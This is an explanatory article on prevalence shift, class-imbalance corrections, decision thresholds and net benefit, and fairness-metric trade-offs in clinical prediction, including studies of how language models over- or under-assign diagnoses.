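The finding is three times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The probability that a patient with the finding is ill also depends on prevalence. It is easiest to calculate using odds, which are the probability of illness divided by the probability of no illness. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the finding are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

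In a training set where half the patients are ill, the odds start at 1 and rise to 3, which is a probability of 75%. Where 10% of patients are ill, they start at 1/9 and rise to 1/3, which is 25%. A classifier trained on the first population will still output 75% in the second unless someone corrects it:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of illness in the new population) / (odds of illness in the training set)

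Here that is 3 × (1/9) / 1 = 1/3. The correction needs no retraining. It shifts the log odds of every prediction by the same amount, here lowering them by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the ranking of patients stays the same. The web application in *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance, lets an outside hospital adjust predictions to its own prevalence.

The correction assumes that the finding is equally common among ill patients in the old and new populations, and likewise among healthy patients. This assumption is plausible when the disease causes what the classifier detects, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. It fails if patients at the new hospital have earlier disease with fainter shadows, or if the hospital uses a different scanner.

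### Why rare diagnoses vanish

Many classifiers pick the most probable diagnosis. With two options, this means using a threshold of 0.5, which gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Because even patients with the finding have only a 25% chance of illness, the calibrated classifier above would then label nobody ill, missing every case while still being 90% accurate.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, saw this happen in simulations. When 1% of patients had the condition, their logistic regression models had a median sensitivity of 0% at a threshold of 0.5. They also trained models on data from women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. At the same threshold, a standard model found 31% of the cancers in a test set of 674 women. It predicted about 65 malignancies when there were 140.

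Common diagnoses also displace rarer ones when there are more than two options. The bowel disease sample had 95 Crohn's patients and 51 colitis patients. If a patient's results fitted both diseases equally well, a calibrated classifier that chose the most probable label would choose Crohn's every time. This could account for some of the classifier's bias towards Crohn's, although the confusion matrix can't confirm it.

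### How balancing and class weights inflate probabilities

Developers often respond by balancing the training set so that half the patients in it are ill. They can discard healthy patients (undersampling), duplicate ill ones (oversampling), or create synthetic ill ones by interpolating between real cases (SMOTE). Balancing helps the model detect rare diagnoses, and in the ovarian study it raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75%. However, the model also learns the wrong prevalence, which causes errors that can be predicted from the odds formula.

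The calibration intercept measures that damage as the shift in log odds that would make the predictions right on average, so a negative value means they are too high. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, including one on undiagnosed diabetes.

| Data | Prevalence in original training data | Intercept predicted by the odds formula | Intercept after balancing |
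|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulation (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 19% | −1.4 | −1.3 to −1.5 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes (Andersen and colleagues) | 4% | −3.2 | −3.4 (undersampling) |

An intercept of −4.6 means that a patient whose real risk is 1% gets a prediction of about 50%. Balancing inflates the predicted probability of whichever class is rarer. In one of the ten datasets, the positive label was surviving sepsis. Because 92.6% of patients survived, the balanced models overestimated the risk of death.

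Balancing the training data barely improved the classifiers' ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones. Andersen and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, and it typically changed by 0.01 or less. In the ovarian study, keeping the original training data and lowering the threshold to 19% gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as balancing.

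Class weights make errors on ill patients count more during training, without changing the data. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) trained a pneumonia classifier on 112,120 chest X-rays, under 2% of them positive. In theory, training with a relative weight β on the positive class multiplies the predicted odds of illness by β / (1 − β). The earlier pneumonia classifier they based theirs on had used a weight of about 0.99, which multiplies the odds by 99 and turns a real risk of 2% into a prediction of 67%. Of the versions they trained, only the one with equal weights was calibrated. Dividing the predicted odds by β / (1 − β) corrected the others.

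Tree-based models may be less sensitive to class weights. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets and measured the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. Class weights raised this gap only from 0.052 to 0.058, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. But four of the five datasets had at most about three negative cases per positive one, so their weights were mild. Liu also found that the odds correction fails after SMOTE, because the synthetic cases change the rarer class's features as well as its frequency. Refitting the probabilities on held-out data did work.

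Moving a classifier to a new hospital can do the same harm even if it was trained correctly. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them on samples with increasingly unequal classes. Calibration generally worsened as the class mix moved away from that of the balanced development sample, and thresholds tuned on that sample no longer suited the new one. Recalibrating with only an estimate of the new prevalence cut the expected cost of errors by 25% on average. Few researchers seem to take this step, as only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

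### Telling a chosen tilt from a defect

A confusion matrix can't distinguish a threshold chosen to reflect error costs from a wrong prevalence built into the classifier. In the population where 10% are ill, the calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.1 flags the 240 patients who have the finding. The uncorrected classifier from the balanced training set outputs 75% with the finding and 33% without it, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the same 240. Because the matrices are identical, an auditor needs the probabilities and the threshold to tell the two cases apart.

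The quickest check is to compare the mean predicted probability with the observed prevalence. Both are 10% for the calibrated classifier, but the uncorrected one has a mean prediction of 43%. If the developers have a sample of patients with known outcomes, they can fit a single shift in log odds that makes the mean prediction match the prevalence, as *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) does.

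The average predicted risk can be right while individual predictions are wrong, if overestimates for some patients cancel underestimates for others. A calibration curve can reveal these errors by plotting observed frequency against predicted probability. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. A calibration slope below 1 indicates one common departure from the diagonal, in which predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

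Calibration matters most near the threshold. Flores and colleagues point out that a classifier can work well at a fixed threshold even if it is badly calibrated elsewhere. With a threshold of 10%, mistaking a 60% risk for a 90% risk doesn't change the decision.

An auditor can't tell from poor calibration alone what caused it, and has to ask how the developers trained the model. One model that Andersen and colleagues tested, which predicted cardiovascular death, had a calibration intercept of −3.30 without any balancing, about as bad as those of the balanced versions.

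The remaining check is whether the threshold matches the stated error costs. If the probabilities are calibrated, a threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as costly as a false alarm. Calculating this ratio sometimes reveals a judgement that nobody stated. Maximising Youden's J, as Yang and colleagues did for chest X-rays, amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence. For a disease that 2% of patients have, that threshold implies that a miss is 49 times as costly as a false alarm.

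Language models often make recommendations with no visible threshold. To estimate one, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to the emergency department. From 1,248 case descriptions, they worked out which cost ratio best explained each model's decisions, given its own probabilities. Without instructions, the ratios reflected a moderate to strong priority on avoiding missed emergencies, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

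They then stated a ratio in the prompt. GPT-5.4 followed it closely, Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini hardly moved when it did little or no reasoning. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for four older models that answered immediately. When no costs were stated, these models labelled 51% to 72% of the women without diabetes high-risk. Only 2 of 12 model-wording combinations responded correctly to larger stated costs for both types of error, and both involved the larger models.

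Following the stated ratio isn't enough either, because most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A model can correctly apply a threshold of 0.1 to probabilities that are all too high. They suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and choose the threshold with the lowest error cost on that sample.

### Net benefit and decision curves

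Net benefit puts both kinds of error on a single scale:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At a threshold of t, the fraction t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. With t = 0.1 it is 1/9, so nine false positives do as much harm as one true positive does good. A decision curve plots the classifier's net benefit at each threshold, alongside the net benefit of labelling everyone ill and of labelling nobody ill. A classifier that doesn't beat both at a given threshold has no clinical use for anyone who weighs false positives against true positives at that ratio.

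The table gives points on the curves for the calibrated and uncorrected classifiers, in true positives per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Calibrated | Uncorrected | Everyone labelled ill | Nobody labelled ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 15 | −125 | −125 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −286 | −286 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −120 | −800 | 0 |

The two classifiers rank patients identically, so they have the same AUC, but at these thresholds the uncorrected one is never better than labelling nobody ill. The ovarian study found the same pattern in real data. The models trained on balanced data had negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so using them would do more harm than referring no one.

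### Evaluating over a range of prevalences and costs

A decision curve covers many weightings of misses against false alarms, but only the test sample's prevalence. This is a limitation because a classifier may be useful only within a certain range of prevalences. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the scan finding affects the decision only where between 3.6% and 18% of patients are ill. At lower prevalences, even patients with the finding have a probability of illness below the 0.1 threshold, and at higher prevalences, even those without it are above the threshold.

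Flores and colleagues propose averaging a classifier's performance over plausible prevalences. The evaluator fixes a cost ratio and asks clinicians for the lowest and highest likely prevalence. For each prevalence in that range, the method corrects the odds, reweights the test patients to match that prevalence and calculates a version of net benefit. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in log odds, so the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 counts about as much as the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

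The average over prevalences reduces to a formula, so evaluators don't have to run this calculation separately for each prevalence. The formula is a version of the log score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, that treats any prediction outside the relevant range as if it lay at the nearest edge. To cover several cost ratios, evaluators can repeat the calculation for each. They can also average over uncertain costs as well as prevalence, but Flores and colleagues concede that the resulting formulas are hard to interpret and slow to compute.

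The researchers tested the approach on predictions of death among intensive care patients. The predictions had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients. At equal prevalence, however, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. Splitting the average into its parts showed that the risk scores were badly miscalibrated for them and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. AUC does not measure calibration, so it did not reveal this problem. Only about 10% of the patients were African American and only about 10% died, and the researchers say that the sample is too small to support general conclusions. The result is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence of a disparity.

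### A cost for each cell of the confusion matrix

With three or more possible answers, one cost ratio is no longer enough. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested language models on 200 synthetic cases of fever, based on records from Nigerian primary health centres. For each case the model had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them that day and referring them immediately. Every cell of the confusion matrix has its own cost:

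| Correct answer | Model: treat here | Model: refer today | Model: refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

None of the three models assigned an emergency patient to stay at the centre, so all scored 100% on the benchmark's older safety measure. But Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies to "refer today". Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, upgrading 51 of the 60 "refer today" patients to immediate referral.

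Gabriel and Olawuyi report average costs of 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and name the Llama model as the best choice under these costs. Their own matrix and error counts give lower figures and reverse the order. The first column below shows the recalculated costs. (The ranges allow for either kind of unnecessary referral among the "treat here" cases.)

Half of the benchmark's cases are emergencies, far more than a health centre would normally see. The expected cost formula that Godau and colleagues recommend allows for this by weighting each row's average cost by that row's prevalence in the clinic. The second column applies the formula to a hypothetical clinic where 5% of patients need immediate referral, 15% need referral that day and 80% can stay.

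| | Benchmark cases | Hypothetical clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Refer everyone now | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B's average cost falls from by far the highest to roughly level with the others, although the model still downgrades 77% of emergencies. Its new average depends heavily on the cost of 8 assigned to each such downgrade, which is less than half the cost of keeping the patient at the centre. Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for the company that runs the triage platform, call their costs illustrative. They also write that the delay would probably be fatal in bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis, and for those patients a cost of 8 looks too low. Raising it to 20 would increase the model's average cost in the hypothetical clinic to about 1.2.

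## Diagnoses that language models assign too often

Language models vary in the diagnoses they assign, much as they varied in how urgent they rated the fever cases. Some assign a single disorder to almost everyone, while others tend towards "no disease". A small change in wording can shift a model's diagnoses a lot in either direction.

### Borderline and narcissistic personality disorder

In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models and six clinicians the transcripts of seven life-story interviews in Polish. Three speakers had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves grandiosity and a need for admiration. The seventh had no disorder. Two psychiatrists and two psychologists had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. The models and clinicians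 gave their diagnoses without a list of options.

Each model read each transcript three times, which makes 336 readings. The counts below follow from the rates that Drożdż and colleagues report.

| Diagnosis | Readings of people who had it | Times models assigned it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 144 | 194 | 141 |
| Narcissistic | 144 | 5 | 5 |
| No disorder | 48 | 73 | 42 |
| Avoidant | 0 | 54 | 0 |
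| Other | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The models recognised borderline personality disorder in 97.9% of readings, against 66.7% for the clinicians. But they also gave the label to other people 53 times, which the clinicians never did. They recognised narcissistic personality disorder in only 3.5% of readings, against 33.3% for the clinicians.

The models misjudged the healthy speaker only six times, so at least 47 of the 53 false borderline labels went to narcissistic patients' stories. In the bowel disease table, too, most of one diagnosis's surplus came from a single related diagnosis.

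Accuracy scores hide this pattern. Twelve of the 16 models got 12 of their 21 readings right, or 57.1%, above the clinicians' average of 51.4%. A model would get the same score by calling all six patients borderline and the healthy speaker healthy. If the sample had contained one borderline patient and five narcissistic ones, the models would have scored about 29% and the clinicians about 42% with the same error rates.

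All of these results rest on six patients' stories, and reading each story 48 times doesn't make the sample of patients larger. The clinicians, who had only a transcript, agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce, so their diagnoses are a weak standard of comparison. The models also erred in different directions. GPT-4o wrongly answered "no disorder" in 10 of its 18 readings of patients who had a disorder, while the four versions of GPT-5 did so two or three times each.

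### Models that answer "no" too often

A tendency to reject diagnoses is clearer in hospital records. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models up to 448 measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and asked whether the patient had one named diagnosis, drawn from a list of 200. They checked the answers against the diagnosis codes for the stay. The models missed between 50% and 77% of the patients who had the diagnosis, and wrongly assigned it to between 15% and 31% of those who didn't. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of each error.

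Yu and colleagues call this a bias towards "healthy", by which they mean only that an intensive-care patient lacks the diagnosis in question. Some of the missed diagnoses were probably unavoidable, because a diagnosis coded at the end of a stay may not show up in the first day's measurements.

The bias is also one of rates, and the counts can go the other way. If 50 of 1,000 patients had the diagnosis, GPT-4o's error rates would mean 25 missed cases and 142 false positives. (The real number of false positives could be smaller, because the researchers deliberately included patients who resembled those with the diagnosis, and ordinary patients should be easier to rule out.)

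The threshold explains part of the problem. Yu and colleagues treated the models' stated confidence as a score and found that the default cut-off of 0.5 was too high. Lowering it to between 0.43 and 0.48, where the rates of missed cases and false alarms are equal, identified another 10 to 15 of every 100 ill patients but also produced more false alarms.

In psychiatric screening, the direction varied between models that read the same interviews. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, tested five models on 555 interviews about stressful experiences. The reference diagnoses came from a separate structured clinical interview. Here are two of the models, next to the accuracy of a rule that diagnoses nobody:

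| Condition | Share who had it | Diagnose nobody | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 73% | 72% | 49% |
| Depression | 15% | 85% | 86% | 77% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 23% | 77% | 81% | 78% |
| Any current disorder | 52% | 48% | 57% | 62% |

GPT-4.1 Mini had the best accuracy of the five on the three specific conditions, but it did no better than the rule on anxiety and depression. GPT-4o Mini over-assigned anxiety disorders. It misclassified 51% of participants, although only 27% had an anxiety disorder. Even if it missed all of those cases, it must have wrongly diagnosed at least about a third of the people without one.

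Zhu and colleagues then examined why GPT-4.1 Mini missed cases. The model wrote a short rationale before each answer, and the researchers counted keywords in those rationales. Rationales for missed cases of post-traumatic stress disorder contained more symptom words on average (6.3) than those for detected cases (4.7). Rationales for missed anxiety cases also contained more symptom words, along with more mentions of coping, preserved functioning and support from family or friends. The researchers conclude that the model often identifies symptoms but gives them less weight when the person seems to be managing.

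That may be right, but keyword counts are poor evidence for it. One sample rationale says there are no clear reports of low mood, anhedonia or hopelessness. All three terms are on the list of symptom keywords, and the paper describes no step for excluding negated ones. A rationale that rules out symptoms one by one could therefore score as rich in symptoms, producing the same result without any discounting. Zhu and colleagues themselves caution that a written rationale need not reflect how the model reached its answer. To test for discounting, one could add a supportive family to an otherwise unchanged interview and see whether the diagnosis disappears.

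### Scores that avoid the ends of a scale

Models sometimes grade severity instead of naming a disease. In the clock drawing test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) had four models score 597 drawings, about 100 at each level. Of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a score of 4.

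Some drift towards the middle is inevitable, because errors at either end of the 0-to-5 scale can only go in that direction. An image model trained on these drawings faces the same limits, so it makes a fair comparison. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, a real but modest difference.

Zhang and colleagues believe GPT-5 can recognise a perfect clock but tends not to give it full marks. They cite the 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but got a 5. But GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5, which seems at least as consistent with a model that can't tell the two apart.

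These errors at the ends of the scale also matter less for screening than they first appear to. The study counts a score of 3 or below as impaired, so scoring a 0 as 1, or a 5 as 4, doesn't change the result. The damage comes from good drawings that fall below the cut-off, and here the models differ enormously:

| Model | Good drawings flagged as impaired | Impaired drawings missed |
|---|---|---|
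| GPT-5 | 19% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 1% |

A clinic that upgraded from OpenAI's GPT-5 to the newer GPT-5.4 without retesting would have nearly tripled its rate of false alarms.

### Explanations, and the experiments behind them

Drożdż and colleagues offer two explanations for the errors on personality disorders. Researchers have written far more about borderline personality disorder than about the others, so that label may have appeared more often in the models' training data. "Narcissist" is an insult as well as a diagnosis, so training that rewards agreeable answers may make a model less likely to apply it to the person telling the story.

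They tested neither explanation. They support the second by noting that the models rated the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems correctly in 41% of readings, compared with 22% for the clinicians, so the models must have detected that something was wrong. But a correct severity rating doesn't show that a model identified narcissism in particular. Retelling the same stories in the third person would be a better test, because the model would no longer be labelling the speaker.

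Another popular explanation is that medical wording makes models avoid extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing all clinical language from GPT-5's prompt and presenting the task as rating the quality of a picture. The share of perfect clocks that received a 5 fell from 22% to 5%, when it should have risen if medical wording were the cause. In a separate test, adding 30 scored example drawings to the original prompt raised that share from 22% to 52%, but the share of unrecognisable clocks that received a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. So missing examples explain part of the effect, and clinical wording doesn't seem to explain any of it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn to avoid extremes from human preferences during training, but prompt experiments can't settle this.

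The best evidence on prompts comes from *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026). Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 versions of a depression rater, and ran each version on the same 189 interviews. The reference was a self-report questionnaire, on which 30% of participants screened positive for depression. Depending on the version, the rater flagged between 0% and 100% of participants.

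Lin compares typical versions of two models that rank patients almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.81 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.80 for Mistral 7B. Per 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on the questionnaire:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Missed | 14 | 1 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |

Lin measured the effect of each choice by changing one at a time. Telling the models to count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported, which changes what counts as evidence, lowered the typical share flagged by 27 percentage points. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", makes no clinical difference, but it still shifted the share flagged by a median of 21 points and by as many as 85.

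The 11 models were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. The larger ones ranked patients better but were no better calibrated. Frontier models may be more consistent, but the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on the clock drawings is a reason to doubt that.

The number of answers a prompt allows also matters. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) contains 24,750 synthetic psychiatric cases, built from formal diagnostic criteria so that the correct answer is known. In some cases the evidence fits two disorders and the correct answer is both. In others, one detail rules a disorder out. Models were prompted to choose one or more of four options.

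| Model | Both diagnoses correct | Only one diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (open) | 55% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini (proprietary) | 9% | 78% |

Open models tended to keep a diagnosis that they should have excluded, and proprietary models tended to give only one when two still fitted. All the models did well on the cases with one correct diagnosis when the prompt was changed to "choose only one answer". *MENTALBENCH* interprets this as a sign that the models have learned the criteria but can't determine how many diagnoses to give. However, the instruction itself explains part of the improvement, because a model that may give only one answer can't add an extra one. The same instruction would also make every case with two correct diagnoses impossible to get right.

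### Changing only the patient's sex

An auditor can also change one fact about who the patient is and keep the rest of the case the same. If the diagnosis then shifts systematically, the changed fact caused the shift.

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses, ten times each for the male and female versions of every case, and combined each set of ten answers into one list. At a medium setting for randomness, the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek, 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

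The published method behind those figures doesn't compare two lists for the same sex. Language models vary between runs, so two sets of ten answers about the same man would also differ some of the time, and only disagreement beyond that same-sex level would count as an effect of sex. Raising randomness to the highest setting cut the overlap between GPT-4o mini's male and female lists from 0.76 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical contents.

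The percentages also don't show the direction of the differences, such as whether women lost a heart diagnosis or gained one for anxiety. To find out, an auditor could take one diagnosis, count the cases where the model gives it only to the woman and the cases where it gives it only to the man, and compare the two counts with McNemar's test.

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o sentences describing symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and asked it to match each one to "women", "men" or "basketball", an irrelevant option included to detect meaningless answers. Among the gendered answers, it chose women for 80% of the sentences about inattention and 93% of those that combined inattention with hyperactivity. When first names replaced "women" and "men", the female shares fell to 39% and 61%, respectively.

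This test measures association rather than diagnosis, so a model could link a symptom to women nine times out of ten and still diagnose men and women who report it equally often. The two versions of the test also differed in the order of the options as well as the type of cue. "Women" always came before "men", while the male name came before the female one, so the model may partly have been favouring whichever option came first. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge this, and Lin's reversed letters show how large such effects can be.

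A model can also show a preference only because it is forced to choose. Tsintsiper and colleagues removed the patient's sex from their cases and asked GPT-4o mini to guess it. The model answered "female" 70% of the time when it had to choose, but abstained every time when it was allowed to.

Even the benchmark for the ADHD test is open to dispute. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan compared GPT-4o's answers with 2,110 adult patients at Dutch clinics, 61% of them women, but older studies found about two male patients for every female one. The name-based answers on combined symptoms almost exactly match the Dutch patients with those symptoms, who were also 61% women, but would count as biased towards women if compared with the older studies.

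### Auditing one model for one use

The model, the wording and the list of permitted answers can each change the direction of error, so a published finding that "language models over-diagnose" some condition is weak evidence about a particular product. An auditor has to test the exact combination of these that patients will encounter, including the software that runs the model. When Lin ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B with different software, a median of 21% of its decisions changed.

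Even a small test can be useful. Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire results to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged the same share of them as had screened positive. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. Some disagreement remained because resetting a threshold changes how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them.

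Lin also tried a threshold for clinics that are more concerned about missed cases than false alarms, chosen to catch at least 80% of the positives among the 40 participants. With this threshold, the raters caught 78% of the positives among the other participants, but they disagreed with one another more often, about 27% of the time.

A correction made in one setting may not work in another. Lin took the average over-rating measured in the first set of interviews and subtracted it from scores in 86 new ones, which used automatic transcripts and a fully automated interviewer. Of the new participants, 34% had screened positive for depression. The typical rater flagged 51% of the group before the correction and 23% after it, so over-prediction became under-prediction.

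## Comparing error asymmetry between groups of patients

Lin reset each depression rater's threshold to a single value for all patients. Even if that threshold balances the errors overall, the balance may still differ between groups. An auditor with a confusion matrix for each group has to decide which figures should match across groups.

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) counted 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications, and only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care. Most disputes over missed and false diagnoses are about four metrics.

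### Four criteria

Write Y for the reference diagnosis and Ŷ for the classifier's, with 1 meaning ill and 0 meaning healthy. The vertical bar means "given". For two groups of patients, A and B:

- Equal opportunity requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B). Ill patients are equally likely to get the diagnosis in both groups, so the false negative rates match.
- Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B). Healthy patients are equally likely to get a false diagnosis, so the false positive rates match as well.
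- Predictive parity requires P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B). A positive result is correct equally often in both groups.
- Treatment equality requires FP_A / FN_A = FP_B / FN_B, where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. Each group has the same number of false alarms per missed case.

These fairness criteria have different denominators, as the measures for a single classifier did. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare patients who have the same reference diagnosis. Predictive parity compares patients who got the same result from the classifier. Treatment equality uses only the patients the classifier misclassified.

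*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity with loans and college places in mind, where the positive outcome is the desirable one. If a diagnostic classifier's positive label is "no finding", equal opportunity requires only that healthy patients be correctly labelled at the same rate in each group. The classifier can meet this requirement and still miss far more disease in one group than in the other.

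None of these criteria measures how well a classifier diagnoses patients. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds. For example, one that labels every patient healthy misses every ill patient in both groups.

(A fifth criterion, demographic parity, requires the classifier to label the same share of each group ill. It makes little sense for diagnosis, because a classifier that never made a mistake would violate it whenever one group had more disease.)

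### Why the criteria conflict

For example, two groups of 1,000 patients might differ only in how common the illness is, with 10% of group A and 40% of group B ill. In both groups, the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients and misses 20% of the ill ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 400 |
| False negatives | 20 | 80 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 600 |
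| False positives | 90 | 60 |
| Patients labelled ill | 170 | 380 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 84% |
| False positives per false negative | 4.5 | 0.75 |

The classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. It fails predictive parity because more than half of the positive results in group A are wrong, compared with about one in six in group B. It also fails treatment equality because it over-predicts illness by 70% in group A and slightly under-predicts it in group B.

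This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied the quantities together in one equation, and it takes only some counting to derive. In a group of N patients with prevalence p, the classifier finds N × p × (1 − FNR) true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) healthy patients gives the false positive rate:

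FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different prevalence (p), their false positive rates must differ unless the classifier makes no false positives.

Suppose a hospital wanted positive results in group A to be as reliable as those in group B, at 84%, while still missing only 20% of the ill. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1/9 × 0.1875 × 0.8, or 1.7%. The classifier could make only 15 false alarms in group A, down from 90, and a healthy patient in group B would be six times as likely to get one as a healthy patient in group A. Raising the threshold for group A wouldn't achieve this, because the classifier would also miss more of the ill.

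*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) notes that predictive value and sensitivity can still both be equal across the two groups under this equation, provided that the false positive rates and the reliability of negative results are allowed to differ. The hospital's 1.7% is an example of this.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of 3,696 black defendants and 39% of 2,454 white defendants reoffended within two years. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the groups, that difference in prevalence alone would make the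 false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Calibration within each group doesn't guarantee predictive parity either. In the scan example from the discussion of thresholds, 10% of patients were ill, and the probability of illness was 25% with the finding and 5% without it. In a group where 40% are ill, those probabilities are 67% and 25%. A score that reports these probabilities is calibrated in both groups. But a threshold of 0.1 flags only the patients with the finding in the first group and everyone in the second, so the positive predictive values are 25% and 40%.

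### How large the conflict has to be

The impossibility result rules out perfection, which no real classifier offers anyway. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness there has to be in total. Their identity applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(B | ill) − P(B | healthy)]

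Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among patients with the same reference diagnosis. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' rates of illness among patients with the same score. Both are weighted averages that give the most weight to areas where the two groups overlap. P(B | ill) is the share of ill patients who belong to group B.

We can check this on the 2,000 patients above by converting the classifier's two labels to scores. Of the 550 patients labelled ill, 400 are ill, so that label gets a score of 73%. Of the 1,450 labelled healthy, 100 are ill, so that label gets a score of 7%. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.101. Group B contains 80% of the ill patients and 40% of the healthy ones, so the right-hand side is 0.101 × 0.4, or about 0.040.

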